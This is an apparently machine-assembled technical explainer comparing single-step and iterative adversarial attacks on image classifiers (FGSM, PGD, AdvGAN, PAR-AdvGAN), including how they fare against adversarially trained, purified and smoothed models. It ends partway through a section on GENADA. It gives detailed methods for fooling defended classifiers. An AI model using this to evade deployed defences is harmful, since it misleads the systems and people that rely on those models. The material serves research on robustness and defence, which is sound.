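# Single-step and multi-step adversarial perturbations, and whether refinement helps against defended models

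## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what counts as a step?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a trained machine-learning model err. In the standard case, image classification, the change to a photograph's pixel values is too slight for a person to notice, but the model assigns the photograph to the wrong class. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep neural networks in 2013, and researchers have since devised many ways to compute such changes. Some methods produce the whole change at once, while others build it up over several rounds, each starting from the result of the last. We need to define a step, and specify what a defended model is defended against, before we can ask whether the slower, multi-round methods do more damage, as one would expect, especially to defended models.

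### The attack as a maximisation problem

A classifier is a function $f$ with parameters $\theta$, the weights of the network. It takes an input $x$, which for an image is a list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each class. The loss $L(f(x), y)$ measures how badly the output fits the true class $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p(y \mid x)$, which is close to zero when the model gives the true class a probability near 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training changes $\theta$ to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$ to raise it.

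The change must be small, because a large enough change could replace the picture with a different one. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits its size. Most papers apply the same limit to every pixel, so the perturbed input $x'$ must satisfy $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where the max norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel. With intensities from 0 to 255 and $\epsilon = 16$, a pixel of value 100 can end up anywhere from 84 to 116. Papers that rescale intensities to between 0 and 1 write this budget as 16/255.

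Some work instead uses the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes, which lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an L2 budget of 1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, allows a change of 255 levels to one pixel, 80 levels each to ten pixels, 25 each to a hundred or 8 each to a thousand. Both norms only approximate whether two images look the same to a person. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, use the max norm throughout but say that robustness under it is not an end goal for security.

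Write $\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)$ for the set of all inputs within the budget of $x$. The attack is then the problem

$$x^{adv} = \arg\max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)} L(f(x'), y),$$

in the notation of Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. This is the untargeted attack, for which any wrong class will do. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a class $t$ and minimises $L(f(x'), t)$. The distinction matters most where classes are numerous and similar. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, worked with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where an untargeted attack may achieve no more than the confusion of one breed of sled dog with another. They therefore also aimed at the class that the model thought least likely, so as to get a dog taken for an aeroplane.

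Nobody can solve the maximisation exactly for a deep network, so every practical attack approximates it. Raising the loss also does not always cause an error, and Kurakin and colleagues note that none of their methods guarantees one. Researchers therefore usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of perturbed inputs that the model misclassifies. A careful count excludes inputs that the model already misclassifies when clean.

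### FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. Let $g = \nabla_x L(f(x), y)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It contains one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value rises. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$L(f(x+\delta), y) \approx L(f(x), y) + \sum_i \delta_i g_i .$$

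The budget limits each $\delta_i$ separately to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, so the sum is largest when $\delta_i = \epsilon$ wherever $g_i$ is positive and $\delta_i = -\epsilon$ wherever it is negative. That gives

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

The predicted gain is $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Because it adds up over pixels, changes too small to see can matter. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the perturbation shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, and $n$ is large for images. The perturbation uses only the sign of each $g_i$, so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a huge gradient. The method finds the exact worst perturbation in the budget for logistic regression, but for a deep network it assumes that the gradient at $x$ still describes the loss at the corner of the allowed box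 that the step reaches.

I-FGSM drops that assumption and takes small steps. Kurakin and colleagues stated it first, as the "basic iterative method" (hence the abbreviation BIM, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, gives alongside I-FGSM as a name for the same thing):

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{ x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\big)\Big\}, \qquad t = 0, \dots, T-1 .$$

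Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size and $T$ is the number of steps. The function $\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}$ limits each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value and to the range 0 to 255. Most importantly, the attacker recomputes the gradient at each new point $x_t$. With $T = 1$ and $\alpha = \epsilon$, the formula reduces to FGSM.

The step size $\alpha$ and number of steps $T$ vary between papers. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one intensity level per step and ran $\min(\epsilon + 4, 1.25\epsilon)$ steps, or 20 steps when $\epsilon = 16$. A pixel whose gradient keeps its sign reaches the edge of that budget after 16 steps, which leaves four extra steps for pixels that reversed direction. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha = \epsilon / T$ with $T = 10$ for untargeted attacks, so a pixel can reach the edge of the budget only if its gradient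 never changes sign.

Projected gradient descent, PGD, starts from a random point:

$$x_0 = x + u, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)}\Big( x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\big)\Big),$$

where $u$ is a random perturbation within the budget and $\Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)}$ is the projection, which moves a point outside the budget to the nearest point inside. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard method. (The "descent" is on the negative of the loss, so the attacker is climbing.) Under the max norm, projection and clipping are the same operation, which leaves the random start as the only difference from I-FGSM. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the guide to a widely used software library, accordingly implements BIM as PGD without random initialisation.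 The random start makes restarts possible: the attacker can run the procedure from many points around the same image and keep the most damaging result.

Readers who look up the formula in Mądry and colleagues or in *Meta Adversarial Perturbations* (Yuan, Chen and Yu, 2021) may find the gradient written at $x$ when it should be at $x_t$. Taken literally, that version would repeat the same move at every step and, starting from the clean image, would reduce to FGSM.

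### Three things called a step

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) define one-step methods as those that compute "only one gradient" and iterative methods as those that apply many gradient updates. A step here is a gradient step, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the attacked model for the image under attack. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of steps.

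A different family of attacks uses a generator, a second network $G$ with weights $w$ that the attacker trains to output perturbations. Given an image $x$, it returns $G_w(x)$, and the perturbed image is $x + G_w(x)$. *NODE-AdvGAN* (2024) describes this as direct inference, with no iterative optimisation at attack time. The term "step" here refers to a pass through the generator, which computes no gradients. Baluja and Fischer (2017) point out in *Adversarial Transformation Networks* that a pass takes less computation than FGSM if the generator is no bigger than the attacked model, because FGSM also has to run backwards through the model. An auto-regressive generator makes several passes per image, feeding its output back in as input and adding a further perturbation each time.

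The generator has to come from somewhere, however, and this brings in the third sense, the training step. At each training step the attacker feeds images through the generator, feeds the perturbed images through the attacked model, and adjusts $w$ so that the model errs more. The attacked model's weights stay frozen, but the error signal must travel back through it to reach the generator. By the chain rule,

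$$\nabla_w L\big(f(x + G_w(x)), y\big) = \left(\frac{\partial G_w(x)}{\partial w}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x'} L(f(x'), y)\Big|_{x' = x + G_w(x)} .$$

The last factor is the same kind of input gradient that FGSM and PGD use, but the attacker uses it to update the generator's weights rather than the image. Baluja and Fischer trained twenty generators against one ImageNet classifier. Each generator had a single target class and trained for 6,400 steps, about a tenth of one pass through the training images.

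A one-pass generator is "single-step" only at the moment of attack, because training it already took thousands of gradient computations. Those computations don't replace PGD's in every respect, since the attacker made them on other images and none of them responds to the current one. An attacker can also split the work this way without a generator. Yuan and colleagues compute one starting perturbation from 100 training images over many updates, add it to a new image, and finish with a single gradient step on that image.

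| Attack | Gradient steps per image | Generator passes per image | Earlier training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | none | none |
| I-FGSM or PGD | $T$ (times the number of restarts) | none | none |
| One-pass generator | none | 1 | many |
| Auto-regressive generator | none | several | many |
| Trained starting perturbation, then FGSM | 1 | none | many |

### What the attacker can see

All of these methods need the gradients of some model. An attack is white-box if the attacker can compute them on the target model, the one the attack is meant to fool. In the formal definition by Tramèr and colleagues, the attacker also has the model's parameters, the training algorithm, the training data and the random numbers used in training.

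An attacker without such access can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and then submit the result to the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it relies on different models often misclassifying the same perturbed input. The formulas are the same, except that the surrogate $f'$ replaces $f$ inside the gradient. The attacker therefore raises the surrogate's loss, but success depends on the target. A transfer attacker may still know a lot about the target. The one that Tramèr and colleagues define knows the target's architecture and training procedure, including any defence used in training, and can draw examples from the same data distribution, but does not have the target's parameters, its actual training set or the random numbers used in training.

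Another kind of attacker can query the target and observe its answers. Researchers disagree on what to call this setting. Wang and colleagues count both query attacks and transfer attacks as black-box, whereas Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, call query attacks grey-box and keep "black-box" for transfer attacks. Generators don't fit neatly into either scheme. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, coined "semi-whitebox" for AdvGAN, a generator that needs the target's gradients during training but no access to the target afterwards. If the same generator is trained against a surrogate instead, the result is a transfer attack.

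### Kinds of defended model

Adversarial training means training a model on perturbed inputs with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write it as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x + \delta), y) \Big],$$

with the attack as the inner problem and ordinary training as the outer one. Since the inner problem has no exact solution, some particular attack has to fill its place, and a model trained on FGSM perturbations is a different defence from one trained on PGD perturbations.

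Ordinary adversarial training computes perturbations on the model being trained, and changes to that model's weights also change how strong the perturbations are. Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which adds perturbations computed on other models that have already been trained. These other models stay fixed, so the model being trained cannot weaken the perturbations they produce.

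Purification cleans the input before it reaches the classifier and leaves the classifier unchanged. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduces DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images by gradually removing the noise. DiffPure adds enough noise to the input to mask the perturbation, but not so much that the content is lost, then removes the noise and passes the result to the classifier.

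Randomised smoothing adds noise as well, but takes a vote. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the underlying classifier $f$ is most likely to give when Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to the input. If the top class has probability $p_A$ under the noise and the runner-up $p_B$, Cohen and colleagues prove that no perturbation with L2 norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

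can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This makes it a certified defence; adversarial training and purification are empirical ones, about which one can say only that the attacks tried so far have failed. The certificate has a limited reach, though. A change of 16/255 to every value of a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has an L2 norm of about 24, and the radii that Cohen and colleagues tabulate for ImageNet run from 0.5 to 3. Against a per-pixel budget of that size, which is the one Wang and colleagues use in their tests of defended models, a smoothed classifier is an empirical defence like the others.

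Calling a model "defended" therefore means little without specifying the perturbation budget and, above all, the attacker's access. Tramèr and colleagues consider security against white-box attacks stronger and more desirable, but they designed ensemble adversarial training for the more modest goal of resisting transfer attacks. If an attacker has the classifier's weights but doesn't know that a purifier precedes it, running PGD on the classifier alone is a white-box attack on the classifier but a transfer attack on the two together. A white-box attack on the combined system must also differentiate through the purifier. Simple backpropagation through every denoising step uses memory that grows with the number of steps. Nie and colleagues report that, because of this kind of difficulty, developers tested some earlier purifiers only with black-box attacks or approximate gradients. DiffPure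 avoids the problem by using the adjoint method, which computes the full gradient by solving a second differential equation and needs only a constant amount of memory. Even with full access, a test may mislead, because gradient masking makes a defence's gradients useless to an attacker although effective perturbations still exist.

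## Why might producing a perturbation in one pass limit control over it?

A single-step attack computes the whole perturbation before the attacker can see how any part of it affects the model's output. Several papers argue that this gives the attacker too little control and so makes single-step attacks weaker. For FGSM, the argument is based on the gradient, which describes the loss only near the starting image. The argument is harder to support for generators, where a trained network produces the perturbation by running once per image.

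### One large step on a curved loss

The straight-line approximation behind FGSM, exact for linear models, holds for other classifiers only very close to the original input, as *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out. An example with two pixels makes the failure visible. Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes to the two pixels, with $\epsilon = 1$, so that each may lie anywhere from −1 to 1. Suppose that the model's loss on this image is, apart from a constant,

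$$L(a,b) = a + 0.2\,b - 2ab .$$

The gradient is $(1 - 2b,\; 0.2 - 2a)$, which equals $(1, 0.2)$ at the starting point $(0,0)$. Both components are positive, so FGSM raises both pixels by the full amount and lands on $(1,1)$. The loss falls from 0 to −0.8, which means the attack has made the model more confident of the right answer. The linear approximation predicts a gain of 1.2 because it leaves out the term $-2ab$, which contributes nothing to the gradient at the start but equals −2 at $(1,1)$.

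I-FGSM with steps of 0.25 begins with the same mistake about $b$, but a small one, and the second gradient corrects it:

| Step | Gradient at the current point | New point | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.2) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.175 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.3) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (1, −0.8) | (0.75, −0.25) | 1.075 |
| 4 | (1.5, −1.3) | (1, −0.5) | 1.9 |
| 5 | (2, −1.8) | (1, −0.75) | 2.35 |
| 6 | (2.5, −1.8) | (1, −1) | 2.8 |

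Clipping holds $a$ at 1 from the fifth step on. The end point is the true maximum. The loss is linear in each pixel separately, so its largest value must lie at a corner of the square, and the other three corners give lower losses of 1.2, −0.8 and −3.2. The attacker needs all six steps to reach this maximum. The rule $\alpha = \epsilon/T$ would allow four steps here, after which the loss is only 1.9.

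How badly FGSM does depends on the budget. With a budget of $\epsilon$, the full FGSM step changes the loss by $1.2\epsilon - 2\epsilon^2$. This is the best result available up to $\epsilon = 0.1$. Beyond that, the perturbation $(\epsilon, -\epsilon)$ is better, and above $\epsilon = 0.6$ the FGSM step lowers the loss. This happens because the gain predicted from the gradient grows in proportion to the budget, while the error from curvature grows with its square.

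Small steps don't guarantee a higher loss either, since a step of fixed size can still overshoot. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) slightly overstates the difference when it says that methods such as PGD ensure an increase in the loss, while one large step does not. Even an attack that increases the loss at every step can end at a local maximum that is lower than the best one available. From a random start at $(-0.5, 0.75)$, the same procedure ends at $(-1, 1)$ with a loss of 1.2, and further steps don't move it. PGD uses restarts to address this problem.

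Whether real networks curve this much within the budget is an empirical question. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that ordinary networks were too linear to resist a linear attack, and their results largely support this. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 made an undefended deep network misclassify 89.4% of the perturbed images. A single linear step worked less well on ImageNet. When Kurakin and colleagues ran FGSM against an undefended classifier, the smallest budget they tried, 2 intensity levels out of 255, halved its accuracy, but accuracy then stayed about the same up to a budget of 32. I-FGSM was more effective than FGSM at every budget below 48. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to FGSM adding noise in proportion to $\epsilon$, which destroys the picture at large budgets, while the iterative methods find finer perturbations.

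Some defences increase the curvature of the loss surface. According to *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, a defence that shrinks the gradient at the training images can make the surface bend sharply near them, which leaves the linear approximation uninformative. The resulting model resists FGSM but little else, which is a form of gradient masking.

### Size, direction, placement and checking

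Control over a perturbation can mean choosing its total size, its direction, or how it spreads over the pixels, or knowing whether it has worked. A single gradient step limits some of these much more than others.

An attacker using FGSM sets the perturbation size, $\epsilon$, exactly, but cannot tell from one gradient how large it must be to make the classifier mislabel a given image. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* that a one-step attack may add excess noise because the right amount is hard to calibrate. They applied FGSM at three sizes to an image of a handwritten 1. The classifier still labelled it correctly at 0.05, but labelled it a 7 at 0.1 and an 8 at 0.2. Another image of a 1 was still classified correctly at 0.2.

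*DeepFool* approaches the same problem by looking for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. Take a classifier with two classes and a score $f(x)$ whose sign gives the class. At each step, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, replace $f$ by its linear approximation at the current point and move by

$$r_i = -\frac{f(x_i)}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x_i),$$

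the shortest move that would bring the approximate score to zero. They repeat this until the class changes. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average perturbation had an L2 norm of 0.19% of the image's own, against 4.7% for FGSM, and took 800 milliseconds to compute where FGSM took 80. On a small MNIST network the ratio was only about three and a half. The comparison flatters *DeepFool*, however. FGSM had to use one size for every image, the smallest at which 90% of them were misclassified, and its sign step suits the max norm rather than the L2 norm in which the authors measured the result.

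Excess size matters to an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) describes FGSM's patterns as easy to recognise and presents an iterative attack that raises or lowers the distortion depending on whether the current image fools the model. Under a fixed budget, though, any perturbation within the limit counts equally, so excess size hurts the attack only if the full-size step misses errors that a shorter one would find. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes models trained on FGSM perturbations that withstand the largest allowed step but fail at smaller ones. An attacker can avoid much of this problem by computing the gradient once and trying several step lengths.

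Changing the length of a step cannot correct a wrong direction. In the two-pixel example, the best point along FGSM's diagonal is $(0.3, 0.3)$, where the loss is 0.18, far below 2.8. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the same limit in practice on some datasets, where FGSM could not fool the model on every image, however large they made $\epsilon$. In Wei and colleagues' targeted attacks on a handwritten 1, FGSM reached class 8 at a size of 0.1 and class 7 at 0.15, but did not reach classes 0, 4, 5, 6 or 9 at any size from 0.1 to 0.4. A targeted attack can also fail because the step is too long and moves the image past the target class.

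FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount because it uses only the sign of the gradient, but a single-step method doesn't have to do this. Kurakin and colleagues also tested one-step methods that use the gradient's values, scaled so that only the largest change reaches $\epsilon$. In the example, such a step goes to $(1, 0.2)$ and raises the loss to 0.64, whereas FGSM lowers it. The step still relies on the gradient at the starting point, so it also moves $b$ in the wrong direction, but less far than FGSM does.

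Single-step and multi-step attacks differ most plainly in whether they can check for success along the way. Wei and colleagues describe the multi-step attack as a feedback loop that changes the input until the model errs or the perturbation reaches its limit. With steps of 0.005, their success rates ranged across digits from 3% to 33% after one step and from 92% to nearly 100% after five. These figures overstate the value of feedback, because five steps could also move each pixel five times as far as one. They found several steps less effective for targeted attacks.

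### AdvGAN and the claim about generators

AdvGAN, the generator of Xiao and colleagues, belongs to the family of generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. The generator's opponent, the discriminator $D$, receives either an original image or a perturbed one, $x + G(x)$, and estimates the probability that it is an original. Training combines three losses. For a targeted attack with target class $t$, the adversarial loss is

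$$L_{adv} = \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(f(x + G(x)), t\big),$$

which is small when the attacked model $f$ assigns the perturbed image to $t$. The discriminator's loss is

$$L_{GAN} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log\big(1 - D(x + G(x))\big).$$

The discriminator's training raises this quantity and the generator's training lowers it, which pushes perturbed images towards looking like real ones. The hinge loss limits the size:

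$$L_{hinge} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\big(0,\; \|G(x)\|_2 - c\big).$$

The hinge loss is zero when the perturbation's L2 norm is below a chosen bound $c$ and grows as the norm rises above it. The generator minimises $L_{adv} + \lambda L_{GAN} + \mu L_{hinge}$, where $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the relative weights. All three parts contribute to the attack on MNIST. The full loss gave a success rate of 98.3%, which fell to 91.1% without the discriminator. Once trained, the generator produced a thousand perturbed images in under a hundredth of a second, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM.

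In *AdvGAN++*, Mangla, Jandial and colleagues (2019) replaced the generator's image input with random noise and the activations of the attacked model's last convolutional layer, reasoning that these inner features are more easily disturbed than pixels. An attacker must therefore be able to read the model's activations at attack time, but does not need its gradients. The generator returns a complete perturbed image rather than a perturbation. The losses remain much the same, except that a plain penalty on the L2 distance from the original image replaces the hinge.

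Both generators run once per image. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PAR-AdvGAN*, write that producing perturbations in a single iteration "limits their control over these perturbations", and that the results may therefore be ineffective against defences. They suggest this happens because the generator keeps increasing the perturbation during iteration. They propose an auto-regressive generator that also receives the original image at each pass. *NODE-AdvGAN* instead attributes AdvGAN's trouble to difficulty balancing visual similarity against transfer to other models. It also criticises iterative gradient attacks, because their hand-crafted directions may explore the space of perturbations poorly.

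### How far the claim holds for generators

The perturbation growth that Zhang and colleagues describe occurs when someone applies AdvGAN repeatedly, feeding each perturbed image back in as a new original. If every pass adds at most $c$ in L2 norm, $T$ passes can move the image by as much as $Tc$. AdvGAN's training doesn't discourage this, because the hinge loss applies to one output at a time. Zhang and colleagues are right that a generator meant for repeated use should have access to the original image and be penalised for the total distance moved from it. But with $T = 1$, that distance is the size of one output, which the hinge loss does penalise. The growth is therefore a reason to redesign AdvGAN before iterating it, but not evidence that a single pass lacks control over size.

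Size is the easiest property of a perturbation to control. The hinge loss penalizes size only on average, so the perturbations for some images may exceed $c$, but the attacker can clip the output to the budget or pass it through a function such as $\epsilon \tanh(\cdot)$, whose values stay between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Xiao and colleagues held all the attacks in their tests to the same max-norm bound, 0.3 on MNIST and 8 intensity levels on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Zhang and colleagues similarly set AdvGAN's limit to 10, 14 and 18 in one series of tests comparing it with their own generator.

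Direction is the more serious problem, and a generator can handle it better than FGSM. The best perturbation for an image is a function of that image, and a sufficiently flexible network can approximate that function in one pass. In the two-pixel example, a well-trained generator could output $(1,-1)$ at once. It isn't limited to the gradient at $(0,0)$, because its training uses the gradient at the perturbed image $x + G(x)$. If the generator initially outputs $(0,0)$ and training adjusts that output by small amounts, training corrects $b$ in the same way as I-FGSM.

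Experiments give this some support. *Using a GAN to Generate Adversarial Examples to Facial Image Recognition* (2021) reports that an AdvGAN++ generator performed comparably to an iterative attack on face recognition, in much less time per image. Results on a robust MNIST model that Mądry's group had published as a public challenge are more relevant, because that model was defended. With access to the model during training, AdvGAN, which produces each perturbation in one pass, reduced the model's accuracy to 88.93%. PGD, which takes many gradient steps, reduced it to 93.66%, and a slower optimisation attack reduced it to 91.69%. A different choice of steps and restarts might have made PGD stronger.

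AdvGAN's low success rates on other defended models also don't prove that it has poor control. Xiao and colleagues used transfer attacks, computing the perturbations on undefended models and then testing them on adversarially trained versions of the same architectures. Across fifteen combinations of model and defence, AdvGAN's success rate ranged from 5.6% to 29.5%. The optimisation attack, which refines each perturbation over many iterations, had a lower success rate in all fifteen. Since refinement didn't prevent low success rates, the most likely cause is that neither attack had access to the defended model. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* cautions that AdvGAN's advantage may not extend to other attacks and defences.

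Mangla and colleagues then reported success rates between 20% and 43% in the same kind of test, still with one pass. Part of that gain over AdvGAN may not be real, because they give no perturbation budget for the comparison, and their AdvGAN figures match those of Xiao and colleagues to the last digit but with the labels for ensemble and iterative adversarial training swapped. If any of the gain is real, AdvGAN had not reached the limit of what a single pass can do.

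### Unfamiliar images and missing feedback

A weaker form of the argument still holds. Training minimises an average over many images with one set of weights, so the generator's output for each image is an approximation, likely to be worst on images unlike those in the training set. Suppose that for another image the loss is $a + 0.2b + 2ab$. The gradient at $(0,0)$ is again $(1, 0.2)$, but the maximum is now 3.2, at $(1,1)$. A generator that has learned to output $(1,-1)$ and fails to distinguish the two images would lower this loss to −1.2. I-FGSM finds the right corner for both images because it computes gradients on the image it is attacking, and these gradients differ between the two images after the first step.

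Generators sometimes settle on a fixed pattern. In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) examined two earlier one-pass generators that attack a middle layer of a surrogate model, and found that they put nearly identical textures on every image. In one case, 424 of the 512 channels in the attacked layer remained largely unaffected. The perturbations were poorly directed and placed, but Nakka and Alahi blame the training objective, and they improved the results without adding passes. They trained separate generators, each to attack a single channel. With one pass, the best of these had an average fooling rate of 84.0% across sixteen undefended convolutional networks, compared with 71.5% for the better of the two older generators.

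Their method also shows that checking perturbations against the target helps. When they tried ten of the generators on each image and counted a success if any one of them worked, the average success rate rose to 93.9%. No perturbation built on an earlier one; the attacker had ten attempts and learned from the target which of them had succeeded. An attacker limited to a single pass can query the model to find out whether it still classifies the perturbed image correctly, but can do nothing further if it does.

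Repeated passes do not supply this feedback by themselves. At each step I-FGSM obtains a new gradient, and with it new information about the attacked model. A generator that merely receives its own previous output obtains none, because two passes produce

$$x + G(x) + G\big(x + G(x)\big),$$

which depends on $x$ and the trained weights alone. A single, deeper generator could compute the same thing in one pass. Feeding the output back may still make a good perturbation easier to learn, by letting the network correct its first attempt with the same weights, but any correction has to rely on what the network learned about the attacked model during training.

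## How can a generator refine a perturbation over several passes?

The designer of a generator that refines its own output must decide what the network receives on each pass and how to keep the total perturbation within the budget. Training is also awkward, because later passes start from images the generator has to produce first. PAR-AdvGAN and GENADA, a 2026 attack on time series, solve these problems in different ways, and neither needs a gradient of the attacked model after training. Some older learned attackers also take several steps but receive a new gradient at each one, which makes them closer to PGD than to a generator.

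### PAR-AdvGAN's inputs and losses

AdvGAN's generator receives only the current image. If an attacker feeds its output back in, the network cannot separate the picture from the perturbation already added to it. Zhang and colleagues therefore give PAR-AdvGAN's generator two images, the current one $x_{t-1}$ and the original $x_0$, stacked so that the first layer reads six colour channels in place of three. Pass $t$ produces an increment $P_t$, which the attacker adds to the current image:

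$$P_t = G(x_{t-1}, x_0), \qquad x_t = \mathrm{clip}(x_{t-1} + P_t).$$

On the first pass, both inputs are the original image. On later passes, the difference between the two inputs is the perturbation so far, so the network can learn to extend it or undo part of it. The paper does not define the clipping limits, but its experiments use a maximum of 16 or 20 intensity levels, depending on the surrogate.

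After each pass, training adjusts the generator to lower

$$\big(1 - D(x_t)\big)^2 + \lambda_1 \|P_t\|_2 + \lambda_2 \|x_t - x_0\|_2 - \lambda_3 L(f(x_t), y),$$

where $D$ is the discriminator and the $\lambda$s are weights. The first term is small when the discriminator takes the perturbed image for an original. The last is the adversarial loss, which carries a minus sign because the attack is untargeted and the attacker wants the model's cross-entropy to rise. Between them stand a penalty on the new increment and a penalty on the total distance from the original. AdvGAN's hinge loss let the generator move up to a distance $c$ for free, whereas here even a small change costs something.

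The two penalties coincide on the first pass, when the increment is the whole perturbation, but they can conflict on later passes. In the two-pixel example, suppose the first pass makes FGSM's mistake and moves to $(1,1)$, where the loss is −0.8. An increment of $(0,-2)$ would reach the best corner, $(1,-1)$, and raise the loss to 2.8. Both corners are at distance $\sqrt{2}$ from the original, so the distance penalty is the same at either. The increment penalty, however, adds $2\lambda_1$ for the correction and nothing for staying at $(1,1)$. If we ignore the discriminator, the correction lowers the generator's total loss only if $3.6\lambda_3$ exceeds $2\lambda_1$. The increment penalty is intended to stop the perturbation from growing, but it also discourages the large corrections that would justify a second pass.

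The measured sizes suggest that the later passes make modest changes. For a generator trained on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, Zhang and colleagues report a "perturbation rate" of 8.29 after one pass, 9.27 after two and 9.95 after three. They give no formula for this rate, but FGSM with a budget of 9 has a rate of 8.79, so it is presumably an average change per pixel value. If so, the perturbation after one pass is already 83% of its size after three.

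The discriminator's own loss is

$$L_D = \big(1 - D(x_0)\big)^2 + D(x_t)^2,$$

which replaces the logarithms in AdvGAN. Zhang and colleagues object that the gradient of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to $D$ becomes very large as $D$ approaches 1, and that over repeated passes it explodes. Its size is $1/(1-D)$, which is 10 at $D = 0.9$ and 1,000 at $D = 0.999$, while the slope of a squared term never exceeds 2. The argument is weaker if the discriminator ends in a logistic function, the usual way to produce a probability. That function has slope $D(1-D)$, which cancels the explosion and leaves a gradient of size $D$ for the layers below.

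### Training on images that are already perturbed

Zhang and colleagues base their design on three propositions. They argue that the generator should have information about the original, so they give it an extra input. They also want its training inputs to include many already perturbed images, especially those that arise during an attack, so they use a training loop. Finally, they add a distance penalty because they think training should limit the distance from the original throughout. These propositions are design requirements rather than theorems, and the only proof in the paper's appendix shows that the derivative of $x + G(x)$ with respect to $G(x)$ is 1.

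The training loop runs ten passes on each batch of images. After each pass, it updates the discriminator and then the generator, and the next pass starts from the images just produced. The derivation treats those images as constants, so the generator learns to do as much immediate damage as it can in each pass. Training does not reward it for moving an image to a point from which a later pass could do better.

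Zhang and colleagues run the generator for only one, two or three passes at evaluation, so passes four to ten are used only in training. When run for one pass, PAR-AdvGAN is a single-step attack, regardless of how many passes it was trained with.

The best evidence for training on the generator's own intermediate images comes from a different attack, *Dual-Flow* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which turns a pretrained diffusion model into a generator for targeted attacks. The original model moves the image a quarter of the way towards noise in six steps. A fine-tuned copy, which also receives the target class, brings it back in another six, and clipping then limits the perturbation to 16/255. After each return step, training extrapolates in a straight line to the finished image, measures the surrogate's loss on it and updates the copy's weights. The next return step continues from the intermediate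 image the copy has reached.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained a version on images with added random noise, so that its training inputs differed from the states it would reach in use. With more return steps, the main version's success rate rose steadily, while the random-noise version's quickly fell. Randomness alone doesn't explain the fall, because another version, which adds noise once at the start and then follows its own steps back, also improved with more steps. Repeated passes evidently help only if training has covered the images those passes produce, and AdvGAN trains only on original images.

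Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the improvement. If the steps are small enough and all the functions are smooth, updating the weights at one return step leaves the loss at the next step no higher than it would have been without the update. The result does not specify how small the steps must be, so it cannot guarantee that six steps are enough.

### Iterative GENADA

Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, attack classifiers that sort time series, sequences of measurements over time, into two classes. Their iterative generator divides the budget equally among $T$ passes:

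$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{ x_t + \frac{\epsilon}{T}\, a\big(G(x_t)\big)\Big\}, \qquad t = 0, \dots, T-1.$$

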